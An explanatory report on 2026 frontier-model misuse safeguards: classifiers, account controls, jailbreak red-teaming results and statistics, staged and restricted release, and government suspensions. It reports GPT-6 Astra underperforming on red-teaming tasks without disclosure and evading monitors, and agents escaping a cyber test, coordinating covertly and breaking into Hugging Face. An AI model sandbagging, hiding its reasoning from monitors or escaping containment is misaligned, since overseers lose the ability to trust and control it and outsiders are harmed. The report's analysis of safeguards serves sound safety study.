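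Willison, a software developer and blogger, objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers to slow down research its maker dislikes. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, attacked the reasoning behind the restriction, arguing that a laboratory worried about AI accelerating its own development should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it (reported in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

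The day after the release, Anthropic said that flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8 and that the API would give a reason for each refusal. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" but kept the restriction. A spokesperson said that Anthropic's terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models, and that the safeguards also protected the American lead in advanced chips.

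*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement giving the company's reason for hiding the limits. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find out what it blocks, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

Secrecy makes a safeguard harder to probe, but it also prevents users from reporting mistakes. Outsiders therefore could not check whether false positives were really rare. A researcher who got a poor result could not know whether the idea was bad or Anthropic had weakened the answer. Even people the safeguard never affected would have had reason to doubt Fable 5's work on AI development.

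### OpenAI's layers around Astra

OpenAI also checks all conversations with GPT-6 Astra in two stages. A fast classifier first flags any content about biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, whether or not it seems harmful. A specially trained reasoning model then compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with their own first stage, which looks for jailbreak attempts. A subject filter should be harder to evade by making a dangerous request sound innocent, but it sends many more ordinary questions to the second stage, which uses more compute.

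For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers, which resemble Anthropic's probes. If Astra's internal activity suggests that it is about to produce something harmful, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines it. If the check finds no harm, the answer continues after a short delay. OpenAI has to retrain these classifiers for each model because patterns of activity differ between models.

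The monitoring system also blocks some dual-use help that OpenAI has not trained Astra to refuse. Ordinary users cannot get help with large-scale automated searches for software flaws, for example, or with troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. In biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that both are less likely to fail on the same request.

The monitor that looks for unauthorised actions by Astra itself runs while Astra works, so Astra may complete a harmful action before the monitor intervenes. In some products, users can review what Astra did and decide whether to let it continue. Some API requests carry nothing that links them to earlier ones. For these, the monitor can examine each request but can't reconstruct the whole conversation or pause it automatically.

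### Accounts, identities and stored data

Attackers can spread a project across many conversations, so developers also look for patterns in an account's activity over time. A new flag is more likely to be correct if the account has a history of suspicious requests, because harmful conversations are more common among such accounts. In the invented example, if the rate of harmful conversations rose from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, the share of flags that were correct after both stages would rise from 31% to 82%. But repeated flags can also be misleading, because a virologist's legitimate work may trigger the same false alarm every day.

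When an account reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI may give it a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. The company can then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, suggest the user apply for trusted access, remove access to advanced abilities, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI acknowledges that action against whole accounts is "a coarse tool" when the same work can be offensive or defensive.

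If a company's app serves thousands of people, banning its account cuts them all off. OpenAI lets such companies attach a safety identifier to each end user's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without affecting the others. Identity checks let OpenAI give verified security researchers more freedom. Because a thief could misuse a trusted account, individuals must turn on extra account security to use Daybreak Blue, the access OpenAI gives vetted defenders.

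To find attacks spread over weeks, a developer needs records of earlier conversations. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic, including traffic from business customers. It promised not to train models on this data, to log each time a person viewed it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. OpenAI kept its existing zero-data-retention agreements for Astra, so it cannot always explain in detail why its misalignment monitor stopped a conversation.

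Anthropic's customers objected to the retention rule, and in September the company announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers will store the records in cloud systems they control, and by default their own staff will do any human review. This protects confidential data but relies on an organisation to investigate its own users. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention, which makes it harder to detect attacks that build up over many requests.

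### Responding to new jailbreaks

Neither company expects its classifiers to stop every attack, so both plan to repair them after release. OpenAI has a rapid-response programme for newly discovered jailbreaks. Before releasing Astra, it searched for jailbreaks itself, found some that produced help with exploits, and added protections against them. Anthropic can respond to a new attack by revising a constitution and retraining a classifier, without retraining Fable 5 itself. It can also investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers, since finding a jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts.

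Fable 5's safeguards needed repair within weeks. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) reports that the model returned on 1 July with a new cyber classifier, after a 19-day suspension over a jailbreak. Anthropic said the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A developer can block everything that resembles an attack much sooner than it can train a classifier to recognise the harmless cases.

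With the release of Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic cut the number of times its cyber safeguards interrupted each session in Claude Code, its coding tool, by about 60%. This was partly because the company had changed its rules to let the model look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them. Some of the reduction may also have come from undoing the increase in false alarms introduced in July. Anthropic still sent requests for exploit writing, penetration testing and searches for flaws in compiled programs to an Opus model.

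## How safeguards are attacked, and how well they hold

Developers can repair a classifier after an attack, but before release they need some idea of how long their safeguards will last. Jailbreak tests therefore measure how much time, skill and repetition an attacker needs to get dangerous help. OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model like today's, and aims to make them slow and laborious to find. Anthropic expects Fable 5's cyber safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

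### What testers measure

Anthropic wrote a set of realistic tasks for its testers, including exploiting software flaws, writing ransomware and taking over a target system. It chose tasks that two weaker models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, could usually complete, so if an attacker could not get Fable 5 to do one, the likely reason was the safeguards and not a lack of skill. The tests therefore measure whether attackers can get ordinary offensive help from Fable 5, but they don't directly measure whether anyone could get the work that only a model like Mythos 5 can do.

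Companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* focuses on universal jailbreaks. A hypothetical example shows why these matter most. Suppose an attack needs ten kinds of help that the safeguards should block, and a jailbreak for each takes 40 hours to find. The attacker needs 400 hours and risks losing accounts during each search. A universal jailbreak that worked for all ten and took 200 hours to find would halve the work. Anyone who found or copied it could then get past the safeguards for a second attack with almost no further work.

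A jailbreak can be broad and still be of little use if the model performs badly under it. OpenAI therefore asks its outside testers to check first how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks, and then how much of the model's ability remains. For cyberattacks, they measure the remaining ability on ExploitBench.

### Attacks on Fable 5's cyber safeguards

Anthropic and Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, opened a public bounty and a private one. Participants in the public bounty attacked Opus 4.8 running with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, while those in the private one attacked Fable 5 itself. Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 and gave several outside groups access. It published the results in June 2026.

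| Attacker | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or very roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, no universal one |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns in each run | Completed 5% of short tasks |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
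| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier jailbreak | One complete Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |

These results look inconsistent partly because they count different things. The bounty figures are shares of attempts, while the automated attacker's 5% is a share of tasks, and it could work on each task for hundreds of turns. The public bounty's 100,000 attempts took about 1,000 hours, an average of 36 seconds each, so most can't have involved much thought, whereas AISI's testers spent days developing a single approach.

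Bounty participants also faced limits that the automated attacker did not. They had no API access, so they could not automate their work on a large scale, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A real attacker with an API account would avoid some of these limits, so the bounties probably make the safeguards look stronger than they are. The private bounty was also short, and Anthropic's screening of participants reduced the number of attempts.

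The definition of success matters just as much. Within hours, AISI found a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws, but it could not reliably get the model to complete a long attack. An attack with many steps gives the safeguards many chances to detect it. If an attacker had a 90% chance of getting each step past them, and the steps were independent, the chance of completing 20 in a row would be about 12% (0.9²⁰). AISI warned against treating its times as a measure of how strong the safeguards are, because its testers spent much of the period adapting their methods to long tasks. Its work was still under way when Anthropic released the model.

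Familiar attacks did much worse than new ones. An unnamed partner of Anthropic's tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5, and the model complied with none of the partner's harmful single-turn cyber requests. 10a Labs, a security company, spent about 20 hours trying to obtain ransomware with established techniques and also failed. These tests are useful, but developers can train classifiers on published attacks, so the results are weak evidence of how well safeguards hold against a skilled person who invents a new attack. The successes by AISI and Trajectory Labs are better evidence of that.

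The automated attacker gives the clearest sign that the new safeguards made a difference, because Anthropic also ran it on other models. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both with their standard safeguards, so the attacker was competent. Fable 5's much lower figure of 5% is also hard to explain by a lack of ability in the model. Anthropic thinks this 5% is not a serious weakness, since some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. But the attacker was an older and weaker model than Fable 5, and a better one might have completed more.

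Developers who use models as attackers also have to make sure that the models use their full capabilities. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that Astra underperformed on safety research such as red-teaming without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A company that tested its safeguards with such a model could overestimate how strong they are.

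### Attacks on Astra

OpenAI ran an automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards. In one part of the search, Astra's side of the conversations alone took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on an Nvidia A100 chip or its equivalent, or about 23 years on a single chip. Old jailbreaks and systematic variations of them produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench. The search also found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them before release.

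Much of this testing was easier than a real attack because the testers had information that attackers lack. OpenAI's own red-teamers could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and testers at four outside companies could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. The four companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which is stronger evidence than the same result from ordinary users would be. However, a jailbreak counted only if it unlocked enough forbidden help and left the model capable enough, so the testers may still have gotten some forbidden answers. OpenAI also doesn't report how many hours the companies spent, so readers cannot compare the result with those for Fable 5.

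### What a run of failures can prove

The private bounty's 2,000 failed attempts do not rule out a worrying success rate. If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest success rate that fits the result reasonably well is the *p* that makes this chance 5%. For 2,000 attempts, that is 1 − 0.05^(1/2000), or about 0.15%. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the limit at about 3/*n*.

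At a rate of 0.15%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9985¹⁰⁰⁰). The true rate may be far lower. The public bounty's two successes in 100,000 attempts suggest a rate of 0.002% for task-specific jailbreaks, although with so few successes the true rate could plausibly be more than three times as high.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 0.15% | Chance of at least one success at 0.002% |
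|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 2% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 18% |

Even the lower rate is not negligible for a model with millions of users. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but in practice they are not, for several reasons, some of which make the result too high and others too low.

Attackers become more likely to succeed as they learn. AISI's testers, for example, found a jailbreak on the first day and built on it to achieve partial success with longer attacks. A success rate averaged over thousands of casual attempts is therefore a poor guide to how likely someone is to succeed on the third day of a promising approach. Once an attacker has a working jailbreak, the next attempt with it is likely to succeed too.

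Many attempts are also near copies of one another. If the 2,000 private submissions contained only 50 different ideas, the test would be closer to 50 independent trials than to 2,000. The same calculation would then allow a success rate of up to 5.8% for each new idea. Similarly, Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found that most successful automated attacks on three Claude models succeeded within the first one or two rounds, and further rounds added little. Attempts at the same request tend to fail together, so treating them as independent overstates the chance that repeated attempts will succeed.

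Account safeguards also help the developer, because an attacker who fails hundreds of times may face a review or a ban. Bounty participants can fail repeatedly without consequences, so the number of attempts is a poor summary of a test. Developers learn more from how many hours skilled people spent, how many distinct approaches they tried and how far each one got.

### Whether a jailbroken model is less useful

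Complicated jailbreaks make a request harder for the model to interpret, and researchers found that they could substantially reduce its performance, an effect called the jailbreak tax. This once gave developers reason to hope that an attacker who got past a frontier model's safeguards might get answers no better than an older model's.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic of how much capability models lose when jailbroken. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, to five Claude models and gave the models five sets of multiple-choice questions, mainly on biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They measured relative loss, so a fall from 60% to 40% counts as a loss of one third.

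Jailbreaking reduced the performance of Haiku 4.5, a small model, by 33.1% on average. Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when there was no limit on its reasoning, and it still scored higher on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models are better at working out what a convoluted request means. Developers therefore have the least reason to hope for a large loss in the models they worry about most.

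The averages probably overstate how much model performance an attacker would lose, since attackers can choose the jailbreak that reduces it least. The strongest attack in the study reduced Opus 4.6's performance by just 2%. It also got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifiers protecting three earlier Claude models. Versions that were better at avoiding the classifiers didn't make the answers any worse. Fable 5's cyber safeguards seem to resist this attack better. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying the attack on them and found no universal jailbreak, although it got some answers to single questions.

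Jailbreaks reduced the models' performance more on questions that required more reasoning. The loss was 21.8% on the most demanding set and 12.0% on the set that depended most on recall. In a preliminary experiment, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% on average on a longer, agentic task. Cyberattacks are more like that task than like multiple-choice questions, so the jailbreak tax may still offer some protection against them.

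A jailbreak may not reduce a model's performance enough to make the model safe. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 completed 88.4% of its trials on the Firefox test. If a jailbreak reduced that rate by 40%, Mythos 5 would still complete about 53%, six times the rate of Opus 4.8, the model that Fable 5 falls back to. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop counting on a meaningful loss of performance when they argue that a model is safe. A developer can still measure the loss from a particular jailbreak, as OpenAI does, but it cannot assume that the next one will reduce performance as much.

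### From an attacker's effort to expected harm

A safety case for misuse has to turn these test results into a claim about harm. In their hypothetical case, Clymer and colleagues do this by estimating how many hours of work the safeguards add and how many novices would persist that long. In simplified form, the extra harm a model causes in a year is *A* × *s* × *u* × *H*, where *A* is the number of people who would attempt an attack, *s* is the share who get past the safeguards, *u* is the increase in each one's chance of succeeding, and *H* is the harm from a successful attack.

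Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people a year would attempt an attack, and that the model's help raises each person's chance of success by half a percentage point. With no safeguards, there would be five extra successful attacks a year on average (1,000 × 0.005). If only 1% of the attackers get past the safeguards, there would be 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. The developer has to judge whether the harm from that one attack is acceptable given the model's benefits.

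Jailbreak tests provide evidence only about *s*. Researchers try to measure *u* in uplift trials, but the results are uncertain, as described earlier, and nobody can observe *A*. Even the estimate of *s* depends on several doubtful assumptions.

The most fragile assumption is that each attacker has to find their own jailbreak. In the example, if someone posted a universal jailbreak online and the developer took a month to block it, about 83 people could use it in that time, assuming attempts are spread evenly over the year. This would cause an expected 0.4 extra attacks, about nine times the risk from the rest of the year. If the developer blocked it within a day, fewer than three people could use it, and the extra risk would be about 0.014 attacks. How quickly the developer blocks a jailbreak can therefore matter more than how many hours a red team needed to find one, provided that the developer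 learns about it. Attackers who keep a jailbreak to themselves may be able to use it for much longer.

A second premise is that an attacker would need to get past the safeguards more than once. OpenAI worries less about a single biology answer that gets past one of its layers, because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help at many stages. This fits what laboratory trials suggest about novices, but it applies less well to cyberattacks. An attacker can copy a working exploit and use it against many targets, and so might need to defeat the safeguards only once. The catastrophes OpenAI plans for include an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system.

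The case also depends on the assumption that the red team is at least as capable as the attackers. Giving testers extra information, as OpenAI does, makes this more plausible. The assumption is reasonable for novices but poor for a state's intelligence service, which could spend months on a task that Anthropic's testers tried for days. For such attackers, the test results indicate the minimum effort an attack would take but do little to show that it would fail.

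### Misuse since release

Developers' threat reports describe how people have misused their models. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025, it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. OpenAI's reports from 2025 mostly describe people using its models to do familiar things faster, without gaining new abilities.

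These cases are weak evidence of how well the newest safeguards work, because the attackers used models with weaker ones. Even Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released later, had no classifiers that blocked cyber requests. But the cases are relevant to a safety case's assumptions about attackers. The espionage group was neither inexperienced nor short of time. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million of Claude's answers for training their own models. Banning accounts does little to hinder an attacker who can create thousands of them.

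Threat reports include only the misuse that a company detected and chose to publish. A report with few serious cases could mean that safeguards work, that few people tried, or that successful attackers went undetected. Threat reports are therefore better evidence of what attackers can do than of how often they do it.

#### The first failures of Fable 5

Within days of Fable 5's launch on 9 June 2026, people claimed to have beaten its safeguards. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its strongest safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. The article distinguishes talking a model out of a refusal from defeating the classifiers around it.

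Researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In response, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model. Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

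Anthropic later reviewed the report and tested other models on the same tasks. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The jailbreak had therefore exposed behaviour that the classifiers blocked as a precaution, but an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

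This explanation is plausible, and Anthropic says it worked with Amazon and the government on the review. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". But these accounts come from Anthropic, whose product was under suspension. The episode also shows the limits of testing before release, because outsiders quickly found a way to get help that Anthropic had meant to block, despite months of preparation and about 100,000 bounty attempts.

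The classifier that Anthropic trained in response stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. That figure covers only one known technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would stop others. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the company also opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform.

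#### Judging how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate the Amazon jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It adds up scores for four things: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Staff can raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but cannot lower it.

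If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, it gets level 0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but one that did so today would score 0 because every scanner can now detect the flaw. If Anthropic's description of the Amazon jailbreak is accurate, that jailbreak would also score at or near 0.

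Comparing the help a jailbreak gives attackers with what existing tools already offer keeps developers from treating every forbidden answer as a serious risk. But as with other marginal-risk arguments, the baseline rises as public models improve, so a jailbreak that would once have counted as serious gets a lower score even though attackers have more help overall.

#### Results that go out of date

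The June tests of Fable 5 also covered an earlier version of its safeguards. Anthropic tightened the cyber classifier in July, narrowed the biology classifier in August, and relaxed the cyber classifier in September. Narrower classifiers interrupt fewer honest users but leave a smaller margin between the requests they allow and the dangerous ones.

Developers also need to test each new version of a model, because it may not resist attacks as well as the last one did. In the attacks Franco ran on all three models, he confirmed harmful answers in 2.72% of attempts on Fable 5, 5.76% on Opus 4.8 and 8.19% on the newer Fable 5.1. He used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase. His requests also covered many subjects outside the classifiers' scope, such as misinformation and fraud, so these overall rates do not show that Fable 5.1's cyber or biology safeguards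 are weaker.

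## Staged and restricted release

Tests before release cannot fully show how well a model's safeguards will hold once millions of people can use it. Developers therefore often give access first to the people they trust most, and may keep some abilities from everyone else. If the developers have missed a problem, fewer people can exploit it before it is fixed.

### GPT-2

OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, a text generator, was the first well-known staged release of an AI model. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. It wanted time to watch for misuse of the smaller versions, and to let other researchers study the risks and work on detecting machine-written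 text.

Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger and preventing other researchers from checking its results. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published a replica of the full-size model, so OpenAI could no longer keep the ability from anyone by withholding its version. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The feared surge of fake text did not follow, which suggests that OpenAI had overestimated the danger of this model.

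OpenAI published the weights at each stage, so it could not have undone any of the releases. A company that keeps its model on its own servers takes less risk when it releases the model to learn from real users.

### From staff to the public

Developers now usually open a frontier model in four stages, though the stages overlap and a company may stop at any of them.

| Stage | Who has access | Safeguards | What the developer learns |
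|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff, and automated systems for training and testing | Isolated computers, monitoring and protection of the weights; refusals and classifiers may be off | What the model can do, and whether it exceeds its instructions |
| Outside testing | Government institutes, hired red-teamers and some early customers | Off for many capability tests, on for jailbreak tests | What the company's own tests missed |
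| Vetted use | Security teams and researchers the company has approved | Identity checks, monitoring and limits on use, with some restrictions relaxed | How much the model helps with real work |
| General access | Anyone who accepts the terms | Refusals, classifiers and account bans | Which jailbreaks and false alarms appear at scale |

A release stage that goes smoothly can be weak evidence that the next one will too. Vetted defenders have little reason to jailbreak a model if the company has already lifted the relevant restrictions for them, so months of vetted use are little evidence of whether the classifiers would stop a criminal. In April 2026, Anthropic planned to address this by testing its new cyber safeguards on an Opus model, which posed less risk than the model they were ultimately meant for.

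### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

That more dangerous model was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) announced that the company did not plan to make it generally available, but would let 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

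Anthropic expected models with similar abilities to spread, possibly to companies that would release them without safeguards. If defenders could find and fix the worst flaws before then, attackers would have fewer to exploit.

The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which make their code public and often depend on volunteers. According to its figures for these projects, much work remains after a model finds a flaw.

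| Serious flaws in open-source software, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers (including some unchecked ones) | About 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. The share falls below 6% if it includes another 827 that Anthropic had confirmed but not yet reported. Anthropic points out that it was still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before disclosure, and that it had probably missed some patches. But it also acknowledges that it was adding work to an already overloaded system. Some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly.

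On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

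### One model with two sets of restrictions

In the same June announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public and described the model's safeguards as robust enough. The final tests may have ended that week, but Anthropic did not explain in either announcement what had changed.

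Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together on 9 June. They share the same weights but have different safeguards, which let Anthropic offer the model's general abilities to everyone while restricting access to its offensive cyber skills. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a separate programme for a small number of biologists, who would get the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards. The cyber safeguards would stay on, so a biologist's stolen account would be of limited use to a hacker.

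A company can use classifiers and account controls to match restrictions to each user's work without training a separate model for each group. The disadvantage is that these controls are then much of what keeps the public from using the restricted abilities.

#### The suspension

Three days after the launch, Anthropic withdrew both models. A notice on the launch page announced the suspension and apologised to customers but gave no reason. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that on 12 June the company received an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

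Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Willison (2026) published a log from a script that messaged Fable 5 about once a minute. His access ended at 9:59 p.m., just over four and a half hours after the government's order arrived.

The government was concerned about a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, but its order also covered Mythos 5, so the defenders Mythos 5 was meant to help lost access to it. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. A second notice on the launch page records that both models were available again.

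The order gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no frontier developer could release new models. It still supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, as long as the law set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. The episode shows that a company can withdraw a hosted model within hours, and that defenders who depend on the model can lose it just as quickly.

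### The government's request about GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices, one responsible for cyber policy and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first such request before the launch of an American model.

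OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, published on 26 June 2026, confirms that the company began with a limited preview at the government's request and told the government which partners were taking part. The Next Web (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the government was approving customers one at a time. OpenAI's executives were vaguer in WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. They said the company sent the government a list and received feedback on it, but they could not explain how the White House chose.

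OpenAI used the preview partly to find out whether legitimate users could still do their normal work with the new safeguards on. It accepted the restriction as the best route to a wider release within weeks, but objected to making government control of this kind permanent because such control kept good tools from users and defenders who needed them. OpenAI broadly released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

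OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. In early June, President Trump had signed an executive order to set up a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before a broader release (Fortune, 2026). But two weeks before the preview, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw a model it had already released, and OpenAI would have had good reason to consider that when deciding whether to refuse.

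### Astra in phases

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, less than a month after announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. It had voluntarily told the White House that it was delaying the release, according to an official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The public version had full safeguards. OpenAI planned to allow advanced cyber work first for a small group of testers and then more widely through Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its programme for vetted defenders.

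The rules OpenAI has since published make that second step narrower than it first sounded. Daybreak Blue alone does not reduce Astra's refusals, because the user's organisation must also have approval for Daybreak Red, the higher tier. Individuals cannot normally apply for Red, so an independent researcher with Blue gets Astra with the same safeguards as the public. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, the user must also have Red turned on for the request itself.

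Astra's release also shows that a company may release a model despite a known weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI still considered Astra safer overall because it was less likely than Sol to break security restrictions in other tests. OpenAI therefore relied more on Astra behaving well, while its monitors had become less able to detect misbehaviour.

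### Who counts as a defender

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners and gave them access. As more people asked for access, both companies set up application programmes with published requirements. The table describes these programmes as of late 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws |
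| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised penetration tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Reviewing code, studying malware, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests and research, with specialised cyber models |

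The conditions in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* become stricter at each tier. An individual who wants Defense Access must show a government identity document and describe their work. For Red Team Access, a company must also confirm that it runs background checks, and a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least two testers with professional certificates. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic forbids some activities in all tiers, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

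These checks establish who someone is and whether they have relevant experience, but not what they will do next. A qualified tester might turn criminal or have their account stolen. Anthropic therefore requires short-lived access credentials and, with limited exceptions, keeps records of customers' conversations. OpenAI forbids customers from sharing or reselling their access, and its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced that the extra account security for individuals would include physical keys from September.

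Joining a restricted-access programme may give defenders little extra help unless it includes a specialised model. On OpenAI's test of advanced cyber requests, such as bypassing a login system, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Daybreak Blue. Daybreak Blue removed the external classifiers, but the model's own training still led it to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

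### Internal use is also a release

Staff start using a model long before the public can, often with fewer restrictions. A capable enough model can harm outsiders during this stage. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a cyber test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would be scored.

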